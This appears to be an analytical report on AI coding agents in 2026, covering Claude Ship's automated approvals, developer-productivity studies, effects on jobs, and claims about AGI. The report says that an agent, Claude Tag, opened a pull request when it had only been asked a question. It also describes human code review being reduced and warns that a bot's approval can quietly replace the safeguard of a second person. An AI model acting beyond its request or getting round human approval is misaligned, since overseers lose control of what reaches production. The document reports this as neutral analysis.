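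The work was also easy to divide, since many agents could translate different files at the same time, each using the original file as a guide. Sumner knew the program better than anyone else, so he could tell which failures mattered and set rules for translating awkward parts of the design. An engineer new to the project would have struggled to supervise the work at that speed.

A port can still have faults that tests miss. Users may depend on behaviour that nobody thought to test. Rust also lets programmers turn off some of its safety checks in marked sections of code, and a close translation from Zig tends to need many such sections. Passing the tests shows that the new version matches the old one in the cases people anticipated, but not that it is safe or easy to maintain.

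Even so, companies spend a great deal of money moving old software to new languages, and many delay the work for years because it takes so long. Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the job would have taken a person four years. In both this job and the Bun port, the agents had many similar problems and a clear way to tell when they had solved each one. A team deciding what a new product should do has neither, so the speed of the Bun port is a poor guide to how fast AI could build a comparable program from scratch.

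### Agents that review and approve code

Once agents could write code faster than people could read it, review became the main constraint. Anthropic said in October 2026 that merges to its main shared codebase had grown from about 2,500 a day to more than 30,000. At five minutes per merge, reviewing them all would have taken about 26 full-time reviewers at the old rate and more than 310 at the new one. By then, Fung's team no longer asked people to review everything. Claude checked style, bugs and tests, while people reviewed changes that needed legal, security or product expertise.

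On 23 November 2026, Anthropic began selling Claude Ship, a set of tools that lets customers work in much the same way. Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (2026) describes its three parts. Code Review looks for problems in a pull request. PR Steward fixes failed checks and responds to reviewers' comments, but can't approve or merge anything. Claude Approvals determines whether a change needs human review, using a policy the team writes in ordinary language.

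Anthropic gives a small example of the whole process. Its documentation had confused a customer by wrongly implying that a certain key gave access to usage data for some types of account. A product manager asked Claude Tag, another Anthropic agent, whether anybody was already fixing it. Although the product manager had only asked a question, Claude Tag opened a pull request with a correction. Code Review found no serious problems, a documentation reviewer signed off, and the change passed Claude Approvals. It was live in the codebase that evening.

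*Anthropic launches Claude Ship, an AI agent that can approve code changes* (The Tech Portal, 2026) reports that, with the right settings, a change can go from pull request to merged code with no person involved. In March Anthropic still reserved approval for people, so its position changed in eight months. People still review some of Anthropic's own changes, which the company sorts by risk, according to Spargo's *Anthropic launches Claude Ship to let AI agents approve code* (2026). Edits to written instructions may need no human approval once they pass the automatic checks, ordinary product changes may need one reviewer, and the riskiest may need two.

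Anthropic says that its Claude Code team merged more than twice as many pull requests in September as in June, while the share it later reverted, or undid, fell by more than 40%. No outsider has checked these figures. Even if they are correct and each change was more reliable, the team may have had more bad changes to deal with in total. For example, if it merged 1,000 pull requests in June and reverted 5%, it would have undone 50. If it merged 2,000 in September and reverted 3%, it would have undone 60. The revert rate also excludes faults that nobody has found yet.

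ITPro's *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents* reports Anthropic's warning that Claude Ship "may miss bugs, security vulnerabilities, or other issues". Anthropic advises most customers to begin with a mode in which Claude Approvals only records the decisions it would have made. Many companies require somebody other than the author to approve each change, so that no single person can slip in harmful code. Anthropic's training material notes that GitHub can count a bot's approval towards this requirement, so a company that forgets to require a person's approval separately could lose the safeguard without noticing.

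Some engineers think the loss of human review won't matter. Ball (2026), in *What I believe about the future of software development*, called code review "already dead" and predicted that people would soon be unable to find a bug in a model's code in a reasonable time. He expected most remaining bugs to come from people asking for the wrong thing. Ball works on Amp, a coding agent, and his account fits small changes and experienced users better than it fits a bank's payment system. He also thought new software would take a generation to replace the old, and that some people would still write code for a living in ten years.

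Thomas Dohmke, who ran GitHub from 2021 to 2025, made a narrower claim in late November about his own teams, which build tools for people who work with coding agents. He had once thought AI writing 90% of code was several years away. "We're past that point already," he told an interviewer for ODSC's *Thomas Dohmke on AI Coding Agents and the Future of Software Engineering*. Like Anthropic's engineers, his teams are unusually skilled with agents and have a commercial reason to use them, so his remark is weak evidence of how much code AI writes at banks, hospitals or governments.

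### The forecast from Davos

At the World Economic Forum in Davos on 20 January 2026, Amodei went further than his forecast about 90% of code and said the industry might be six to twelve months away from a model doing "most, maybe all of what SWEs [software engineers] do end to end". That work includes planning, testing and fixing as well as writing code. He later set out five steps for Patel, and this forecast is close to the third and fourth, in which AI does 90% and then all of an engineer's present tasks.

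The window opened in July 2026 and closes in January 2027. At the end of November, the published evidence did not show that AI had reached either level, even at the companies that use it most. Claude led only 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August and did none of the measured work fully autonomously. The index includes research as well as engineering, so the figure for software engineers alone may be higher. But Anthropic's engineers were still reviewing risky changes in November, and AI is probably much further from either level outside the AI companies.

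The share could still change a great deal before the window closes. If it kept gaining about four percentage points a month, its average from February to August, it would reach about 47% in January. But new technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. On such a curve, the odds, p / (1 − p), where p is the share, grow by a constant factor each month. They rose from about 0.01 in February to 0.35 in August, a factor of 35 in six months, or about 19 in five. At that rate, the odds would be about 6.8 in January, a share of 87%.

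Two measurements can't show which curve is right, and the tasks that remain after the first quarter may be harder to hand over. If the S-curve is right, "most" would still come true at Anthropic, at least if leading a task under supervision counts as doing it end to end. "All" would require something close to AL5 across an engineer's whole job, and Anthropic had not recorded that level for any kind of work by August. Amodei only raised the possibility, so he would not be proved wrong if it didn't happen, but employers who planned on needing almost no software engineers by early 2027 would have planned too soon.

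## What studies found about developers' output and jobs

The companies with the highest figures for AI-written code employ a small fraction of the world's programmers, and few other employers record which lines AI wrote. Researchers therefore have to survey developers or analyze code to estimate a figure for the whole profession.

Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a program to recognise AI-written functions in Python code. A function is a block of code that does one job, such as sorting a list. Most of the human-written examples came from code posted on GitHub in 2018, before AI models could write usable programs. For the AI examples, one language model described each human function in English and another wrote a new function from the description. Because the two functions in each pair did much the same job, the detector had to rely on differences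 in style rather than in what the code did.

Given one AI-written and one human-written function, the detector rated the AI-written one as more likely to be AI's work about 96% of the time. It still made mistakes, so Daniotti and colleagues corrected for them:

AI share = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

For example, suppose a detector flags 90% of AI-written functions but also 8% of human-written ones. If it flags 32% of a large batch, the AI share is (0.32 − 0.08) / (0.90 − 0.08), or about 29%.

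Nolan's figure, that AI wrote 29% of American Python functions, comes from the version of the study published in *Science*, Daniotti (2026), and refers to the end of 2024. The share was 23% to 24% in Germany and France and 20% in India. The American share had been 5% in 2022, according to ITPro's *AI coding is taking off in the US*. The 29% is close to the share Google reported for its own new code in October 2024, which makes the company figures from that period more believable. But the study covers only open-source Python, and its data stop two months before Anthropic released Claude Code, so it provides a good baseline for Amodei's forecast of March 2025 but can't show whether the forecast came true.

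Newer estimates are less reliable. *The Hype Meets the Data* (Askayo, 2026) reports a survey of 7,258 web developers, who said AI generated about 56% of their code on average, up from 28% a year earlier. beSpacific's *State of Web Dev AI survey* (2026) reproduces a warning that developers who already use and care about AI were probably more likely to answer. The average also weights every developer equally, regardless of how much code they write.

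*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) checked pull requests in 2,135 open-source projects for traces of AI tools, such as a credit to the tool. The projects belonged to AI developers and other organisations with AI projects. By the end of the period studied, 17% of pull requests had such traces. That is a minimum, because a developer who pastes in code from a chatbot leaves no trace. A narrower count, which METR (2026) cited in February, put Claude Code's share of all GitHub commits at about 4%. These figures are far below "nearly all", though they don't cover all the code in the world.

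### METR's trial of experienced developers

Between February and June 2025, METR ran a trial to test whether AI saved developers time, which even an exact count of AI-written functions would not show. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial. Sixteen developers listed 246 bug fixes, new features and other real tasks in large open-source projects that they had worked on for an average of five years. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and METR then randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid its use.

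Because a coin toss decided which tasks were done with AI, those tasks should have been no easier on average than the others. The developers also had to define each task before the toss, so producing more code or splitting one job into several couldn't make AI seem more useful than it was. METR paid them $150 an hour and recorded their screens to see how they spent the time.

The tasks took developers 19% longer with AI. They had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of 38% to 39%.

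In the recordings, developers with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, but they spent time writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking the results. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they made major changes to the code they kept. The projects averaged more than a million lines, and the AI lacked the developers' knowledge of the projects' unwritten rules. AI slowed developers down more on the tasks they knew best. When developers could use AI, they produced 47% more lines of code for each hour they had expected a task to take, though it isn't clear whether the extra lines slowed the work.

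The trial can't show how later tools affect developers' speed. Most of the developers used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet in the code editor Cursor, and only 44% of them had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues found no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of practice, but that is little evidence about agents that work alone for hours. They also said that AI might speed people up a lot in small new projects or unfamiliar code. The trial had only 16 developers, and METR's range of plausible values for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%.

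Still, the trial overlapped with the six months covered by Amodei's forecast, and it is good evidence that some highly skilled programmers gained nothing from AI in that period. It also shows that developers can be wrong even about whether AI makes them faster or slower, so claims of large gains based only on their impressions deserve little weight.

### Why METR could not repeat it

METR began another study in August 2025, with ten of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. This time the original developers took 18% less time with AI, with a plausible range from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with a range from 15% less to 9% more, so both results are consistent with no effect.

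METR believed the true gain was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join the trial, and 30% to 50% of those who joined said they held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One developer avoided listing any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably drove away more people.

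If developers keep some tasks out of a trial, the trial can miss most of the time AI would save. Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI would save 5% of the time on seven of them and 60% on the other three. If she lists all ten, the trial should measure a saving of (7 × 5% + 3 × 60%) / 10, or 21.5%. If she leaves out the three that suit AI best, it should measure only 5%.

Agents also made tasks harder to time. A developer might start an agent on one task and work on something else while waiting, and it is unclear how many of those minutes to count toward the first task. METR called its results "only very weak evidence" of how much faster developers had become.

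*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tried to estimate how much the missing tasks and developers affected the results. It put the overall speed-up in METR's data at 6%, or 20% under assumptions chosen to favour AI. Even 20% may be too low for people who run several agents at once, since few of them would agree to give up the agents for half their work. Their reluctance shows that they value the agents, but it may not mean that they work faster, since developers in the first trial also valued tools that slowed them down.

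### A company that set out to double its output

Studies that use company records don't have the problem of finding volunteers. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), He, Agarwal and colleagues studied a software company with several hundred engineers. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company did not limit spending on AI coding tools. The records covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

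In early 2025 the average active developer at the company opened 21.2 pull requests a month. By April 2026 the number was 44.3, or 2.09 times as many. The company labelled about 90% of all pull requests as AI-authored by then. Average spending on Claude Code had reached $856 a month per developer, or about $19 per pull request.

AI may not have caused the whole increase, because other things at the company changed over the same period. So He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, and measured the change against that of developers whose AI use had not changed in the same months. They estimated that output rose to 1.46 times its earlier level. Only about 12% came when a developer first adopted AI, and the rest came as developers used it more. But productive developers also tend to use AI more, so some of the later gain may not be due to AI. Two stricter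 methods put the average effect of adoption at only about 14% and 18%, and neither result was statistically significant. He and colleagues argue that these methods miss part of an effect that grows over time.

Developers don't seem to have split their work into more pull requests to meet a target, because the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. New features and bug fixes increased more than routine maintenance did, and extra working days accounted for at most a fifth of the gain. These checks make cheating unlikely, but they don't show how much the extra code was worth. AI often writes longer code than a person would, so larger pull requests are weak evidence of more work.

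The company's experience tests Greenblatt's guess that productivity would rise less than twofold if AI wrote 90% of the code. Its figure of 1.46 fits that guess well, although AI's share was about 90% of pull requests rather than lines, and pull requests are only a rough measure of productivity. The company was also unusually favourable to AI, so most others would probably have gained less.

The gains depended heavily on the age of the code. Adopting AI raised output by about 44% in projects started since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% could be due to chance. This may help explain why METR's developers, who worked on projects about ten years old, gained nothing. It also suggests that a start-up's results are a poor guide to what a bank with 30-year-old software can expect.

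### Less human review

The number of pull requests at the company grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that people reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share they left written comments on fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that AI reviewers checked rose from 19% to 84%.

Code quality did not fall sharply. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that reverted earlier changes stayed about the same. But some faults may take longer to find with less human review, and the revert rate doesn't measure how much code works now but will be hard to change later.

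*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research, reports less reassuring results from a wider dataset, in which the software company Faros AI tracked 22,000 developers on 4,000 teams. By May 2026 individual developers were still producing more with AI, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had grown several times faster than output. Faros sells tools for measuring engineering teams, so it benefits when managers worry about such problems. Its findings are compatible with those of He and colleagues, since a team can fix a bug with a new change instead of reverting the old one.

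The open-source projects in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* show a smaller difference in review rates. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate for AI-assisted ones was typically about eight percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a few very active people produced much of the unreviewed AI code.

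### From written code to used software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked software from the first lines of code to the apps people download. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and used Microsoft's internal records to determine when many of them adopted AI tools. They compared each adopter with a similarly active developer from a year earlier, because many apparent non-users at the time of the study might have been using AI privately.

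Autocomplete raised the number of commits by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the total gain to about 140%, and agents that work alone brought it to 180%. But the gain was much smaller at later stages of the work.

| What they counted | Level after adopting all three kinds of tool (before = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
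| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

If a developer's code grew to 17.3 times as many lines as before, and the developer still typed as many lines as before, AI would have written 16.3 of every 17.3 lines, or 94%. So a developer could pass Amodei's 90% while putting out only 30% more releases, which are numbered versions packaged for others to use.

Some of the lost gain was probably never worth much, since agents tend to inflate counts of lines and commits. A developer may also try several ideas and drop most of them. Demirer and colleagues attribute the main loss to the work people still do after the code is written, such as reviewing it, combining it with other changes and preparing a release.

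They estimated how well extra AI output can make up for a lack of human effort at the next stage. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. At zero, the two are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, and higher values mean that more of one can better replace the other. Demirer and colleagues found a value of 0.25. If code (C) and human effort (H) matter equally and both start at 1, this value gives:

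output = (½ × C^−3 + ½ × H^−3)^(−1/3)

If the amount of code doubles while human effort stays the same, output rises to 1.21 times its original level. With ten times as much code, it rises to about 1.26 times that level, and more code barely raises it further. The equal weights are only for illustration, but the formula shows why a huge increase in code can lead to a small increase in releases. As in the speed-up formula for a single programmer, the limit rises only if AI also takes over some of the later work or people can do that work faster.

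The gain shrank again after release. Demirer and colleagues counted new apps in the Apple App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and the download site SourceForge. The number of new apps rose from mid-2025, with a sharp rise at Apple and Chrome and little change at SourceForge. But total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by ratings or downloads, did not rise in any of the four, and the share of new apps with almost no users rose.

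The new apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find the good ones. People also have limited time to try new apps, so use might have stayed flat even if the apps were excellent. The data leave out most software that companies write for themselves or sell to other businesses. For example, a hospital that used AI to fix its appointment system would benefit without adding an app to these stores.

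The study is strong evidence against using lines of code or commits to measure finished software. It is weaker evidence about what the newest agents can do, because it averages results across tools released between 2022 and 2026. If agents become reliable enough to review and release code without people, the later figures in the table could move closer to the earlier ones.

### What this means for jobs

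Job forecasts became more immediate as agents improved. In November 2026 Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, told CNN that software engineering jobs would begin to disappear before the end of the year. Companies cut some engineering jobs every month, so a forecast that jobs will "begin" to disappear is almost always true, and hard to test unless it gives a number, such as a 5% fall in the number of American software developers during 2027.

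Higher output per developer also doesn't show whether companies will need fewer developers. A company that wanted a fixed amount of software could manage with about 32% fewer developers if each produced 1.46 times as much. But the company that He and colleagues studied wanted more software. Its total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while each active developer's output grew 2.09-fold, so the number of people opening pull requests rose by nearly half. Some of them were managers who had previously written little code, and the company may have been growing anyway.

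The clearest warning concerns young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used records from ADP, which runs payroll for millions of American workers. They compared people of the same age in jobs more and less exposed to AI, allowing for changes that affected a whole employer. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed jobs had fallen by 13% relative to the less exposed ones. Employment among software developers of that age was nearly 20% below its late 2022 peak by July 2025, while older developers had kept their jobs. Their August 2026 update, whose title begins "No Widespread Displacement", put the gap for young workers at 19%.

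A gap like this can open without anyone being fired, because the number of young developers falls if employers stop replacing junior staff who leave or are promoted. This is much milder than the end of programming, but it is bad news for people finishing computer science degrees. If it lasts, there will also be fewer experienced engineers in ten years to check what AI produces.

Studies of output disagree about whether AI gives employers a reason to prefer senior staff. Daniotti found that using AI for 29% of code was associated with a 6.2% rise in commits for senior developers and no clear rise for those early in their careers, although the newest developers used AI the most. Senior developers may be quicker to spot AI's mistakes. A separate study by He and colleagues found an output gain of 27% for ordinary engineers and 42% for senior ones, but the difference could have been due to chance.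 Demirer and colleagues found larger effects among less active developers, who are not necessarily less experienced. These results don't yet explain the fall in junior employment.

Remote work is another possible explanation for reduced hiring of junior engineers. They learn partly from colleagues who sit nearby, and an experienced engineer at home may be less likely to notice that a newcomer is stuck. Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais, in *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers* (2023), found that engineers who worked in the same building as their teammates received more comments on their code, and that most of this advantage disappeared when the offices closed in 2020. Employers who went remote would then have a reason to hire fewer beginners even without AI. Programming is both easy to do from home and highly exposed to AI, so simply comparing occupations can't separate the two causes.

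Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen tested whether remote work explained the decline by leaving out jobs that people can do remotely. They still found a decline among young workers in jobs exposed to AI, and their result also held when they left out technology companies. Remote work is therefore unlikely to explain the whole pattern, but it could still explain part of the fall among programmers, because the test left out the jobs most like theirs.

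Job advertisements also point to causes other than AI. On the job site Indeed, American advertisements for software developers more than doubled between early 2020 and early 2022, then fell to about a third below their pre-pandemic level by mid-2025. The fall started before ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and long before coding agents worked well. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, which made it harder for young technology companies to raise money. That year, a change in American tax law also made companies deduct the cost of developing software over several years instead of all at once. Many employers had also hired too many people during the boom.

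AI is therefore a poor explanation for the start of the decline, though it may explain why junior hiring stayed weak. The effect of a single shock in 2022 would normally fade, but the gap for young workers appears to have been wider in 2026 than in 2025, which makes AI a more plausible cause than it was a year earlier. The gap is still far smaller than the loss of most programming jobs, which Eric Schmidt wrongly predicted for 2026.

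### What developers report, and what each method can show

Surveys indicate that most developers now use AI. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, found in its *Developer Survey 2025* that 84% of respondents used AI tools or planned to, and 51% of professional developers used them daily. According to He and colleagues, more than 70% of developers reported daily use in the 2026 survey, which Stack Overflow (2026) opened in June.

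A change in the question may explain part of the apparent rise of about 20 percentage points. According to Our World in Data, the older surveys asked about AI in the "development process", while the 2026 survey asked about AI tools or agents in the person's "role at work". Someone who used a chatbot only for emails could answer yes to the new question but not to the old one. Frequent visitors to Stack Overflow are also more likely to see its survey. A separate Stack Overflow poll in April 2026 found that daily use of agents at work had risen from 14% to 37% since the 2025 survey.

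Daily use doesn't mean that AI writes most of the code. In a Stack Overflow (2026) poll on how people learn, published in March, only 1% relied on AI alone. The most common obstacle was lack of trust in its answers, named by 38% of daily users and 47% of weekly users.

Surveys are worse at measuring how much AI helps. In May 2026, METR (2026) asked people separately how much faster they worked with AI and how much more value they produced. The two can differ greatly because people may spend the time they save on tasks that hardly matter. METR warned that respondents struggle to answer complicated questions about quantities, as its 2025 trial had shown.

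The claim that AI writes the code is about authorship, but most of the studies measure something else.

| Method | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting AI's style in public code (Daniotti and colleagues) | Roughly what share of functions AI wrote | The share in private code, or whether the code was useful |
| Randomised trial (Becker and colleagues) | Whether AI changed the time needed for particular tasks | The share AI wrote, or gains on tasks people won't do without it |
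| One company's records (He and colleagues) | How output and review changed as the same people used AI more | What happens at a typical company |
| GitHub activity and app stores (Demirer and colleagues) | How much of the gain reaches releases and users | The value of software that companies keep for themselves |
| Payroll records (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen) | Which groups lost ground in employment | Whether AI wrote the code their employers used |
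| Surveys (Stack Overflow) | How many respondents say they use AI | AI's share of the code, or the time it saved |

To test the claim for the whole profession, researchers would need to choose employers at random, including banks, hospitals and government departments as well as technology companies. They would then need to match the logs of each employer's AI tools to the lines of code it merged. Such a study could measure AI's share of all code, which is now guessed at, but researchers would still need a separate measure of whether the software did anything useful.

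## Claims in 2026 that AGI has arrived

On 23 March 2026 the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, when an AI system would be able to "essentially do your job", meaning start, grow and run a technology company worth more than a billion dollars. "I think it's now," Huang replied. "I think we've achieved AGI."

The rest of the exchange, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang*, makes this a much smaller claim. Fridman had proposed the definition and admitted that it was perhaps ridiculous. Huang then made it easier to meet by pointing out that Fridman had said a billion but "didn't say forever". He said it was "possible" that an agent could build a simple app that a few billion people used for 50 cents, and that went out of business soon afterwards. But he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at "zero percent", so his answer to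 whether AI could do his own job was no.

Two years earlier, Huang had expected AGI by 2029 if it meant passing every test that people take. When he said in 2026 that it had arrived, he was using Fridman's definition instead. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*, points out that few AI researchers would accept this definition, which is narrower than most because building a successful business might not take every human cognitive skill.

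Four academics at the University of California San Diego had made a more serious case in the journal Nature in February. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026) argued that current systems are generally intelligent "by reasonable standards", as quoted in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* on the philosophy site Daily Nous. That conclusion depends on which standards are reasonable. Chen and colleagues wanted fair comparisons without a bias towards human ways of thinking. For example, people who can't do physics and misremember dates still count as generally intelligent, so the same failings shouldn't disqualify a model.

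One objection is that this judges both people and language models only by their answers, even though engineers know they trained the models to predict text. A good answer from a model may therefore show only that it has seen many similar questions. The objection is weaker when the task is new to the model, which is why tests with unfamiliar problems later became important to the argument.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks AGI arrived even earlier. In Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, he distinguishes how general a system is from how good it is. A pocket calculator is superhuman at a narrow task. He considers the first large language models general, though they were barely articulate, because a user could ask them to do almost anything. He and the computer scientist Peter Norvig declared on these grounds in 2023 that AGI had arrived. This is a defensible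 use of the word "general", but it makes AGI a modest achievement, since few employers would have used a 2023 model to do a whole job.

At the other extreme, *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that AGI is impossible. A common reply is that a computer could do whatever a brain does, because brains are physical systems and computers can in principle simulate any physical system. The essay argues that this reply proves nothing, and that audits of benchmarks have undermined the evidence of progress. Faulty benchmarks are a good reason to distrust particular scores, but they can't show that no machine will ever be generally intelligent.

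During the year, company leaders moved closer to saying that AGI had already arrived. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, suggested some models had reached a kind of AGI because Claude could code about as well as the company's best engineers, though this is evidence about only one occupation. Soon after Huang's interview, Greg Brockman of OpenAI said he was "basically 70 to 80% there" and expected AGI within a couple of years, according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*. He expected it to be "jagged", meaning much better at some tasks than others. In late July, Sam Altman went further, telling a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity," according to Mint's *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI is now at 'singularity' stage*. The term usually means the point at which AI improves too fast for people to predict or control.

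### Brockman's statement about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* quotes Brockman as saying at the press briefing, "For me personally, I do think we're there." TNW's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) reports that he left readers to decide for themselves whether Astra qualified. He thought people looking back in a few years might decide that AGI had arrived with "about this model". Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he ended the briefing with that welcome.

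These statements express a personal belief and a guess about how other people will see it later. OpenAI did not make the claim as a company, and its launch materials don't call Astra AGI. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* in the newsletter Tech Trenches. He had also called it a "gray, fuzzy thing", which led Siegler to sum up his answer as "yes-ish" in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*.

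Brockman told reporters that he had once expected AGI to come in one big moment, but that it had come in bits and pieces. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, reports that he gave special weight to computer use, the ability to work through a screen as a person does, for example by filling in forms and moving between web pages. A gradual arrival is plausible, but it would leave no particular reason to date AGI to a product launch.

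Days earlier, Altman had called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" on the Sources podcast. He also said it was "sort of" here, or "close, at least", and that declaring it would have no significance, according to the Australian publication Information Age. The two men largely agreed about what Astra could do but disagreed about whether the label was worth using, and Altman was inconsistent about the label. At a preview for important customers, he said he expected Astra to be the first model to invent new things that mattered, which he called "a very AGI-like thing", according to Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026).

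Huang also wrote on X on Sunday 6 September that AGI had arrived with Astra. In *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, Roytburg (2026) counted this as the third time Huang had declared AGI. Huang did not mention the billion-dollar company. Gary Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial reason to make the claim, since OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's chips.

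### What Astra did on ARC-AGI-3

The most widely quoted evidence for Brockman's view was a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games. The player gets no instructions and has to work out what each move does and what counts as winning, then plan how to win. The ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that runs the test, first tried the games on about 500 members of the public, and people could solve all of them.

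The score also depends on how many moves the player makes. ARC Prize set the human baseline for each level at the median number of moves among the people who finished it. A model that makes many unnecessary moves before finding the solution loses marks, so a score of 60% doesn't mean that it solved 60% of the games. People lose marks too, and OpenAI estimated from ARC Prize's logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

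ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and uses compaction to shorten long conversations. The table gives Astra's scores on unpublished games at four of its six reasoning levels.

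| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had explained why memory matters so much. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each turn. When the record grew longer than 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used a summary instead of deletion, the score of its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

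A person tested under the Standard harness would forget everything after each move except what she had written in a notebook, so her score would depend on her note-taking as well as her play. The human testers kept their memories, which makes the adapter the fairer comparison with people. The adapter is also closer to how customers use the model. But ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the Standard harness too. That is reasonable, because anyone who works on a long project has to decide what to write down.

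Hidden reasoning can't fully explain the gap. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that with reasoning effort set to none, Astra still scored 96.7% in the adapter, 34 points above its best Standard score. If that setting left little hidden reasoning to keep, most of the gain probably came from how the adapter preserved the conversation. In the Standard harness, Astra did better with no reasoning than with a little. With none, it may have put more of its thinking into the notes, which the harness kept, though ARC Prize does not say so.

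The most misleading comparison was between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. That is still eight times Sol's score, and GPT-5.5, the model before Sol, had scored only 0.4%. ARC Prize called Astra a "noticeable step-function change". In the adapter, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and on average it used about half as many as the baseline. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead on this measure even after models could solve the games.

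ARC Prize nevertheless wrote that it was "not claiming that it is AGI". When it launched the test, it had said that a perfect score would not prove AGI, which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. The games cover a narrow range of skills. Their rules never change, the same move always has the same effect, and each game has a definite goal. A lawyer's client, by contrast, may not know what he wants and may change his mind halfway through. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that the test measures "fluid intelligence", the ability to handle new problems, and leaves out much of the rest of intelligence.

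The result is evidence against the view that language models can only repeat patterns from their training, because Astra worked out rules it had not been told and used them well. But it did so within a single game. Richard Sutton objected in 2025 that models stop learning once companies release them, and a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 would not show otherwise.

### Astra under OpenAI's charter

OpenAI's charter asks for "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Each part of the definition needs different evidence.

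Astra made the most progress toward being "highly autonomous." On OSWorld 2.0, a newer version of the computer-use test, it scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took 75 minutes, according to Business Standard. But Astra scored only 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can carry a business process through several steps. In the months before Astra's release, OpenAI's agents had often needed human help to complete tasks that took several hours. Astra may need less help, but it is not yet "highly" autonomous because it can't finish most multi-step office processes.

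The word "systems" in the charter covers a model together with its harness and tools, so OpenAI can properly count the adapter score.

Showing that a model can "outperform humans" requires comparing it with people doing the same work. ARC-AGI-3 compares models with people, but on puzzle games rather than jobs. OpenAI has a more suitable test, GDPval, which covers tasks from 44 occupations. Tech Trenches noticed that it was missing from both the launch announcement and the technical documentation. The omission doesn't show that Astra did badly, but Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra ranked well below Sol's earlier position on a version of GDPval run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

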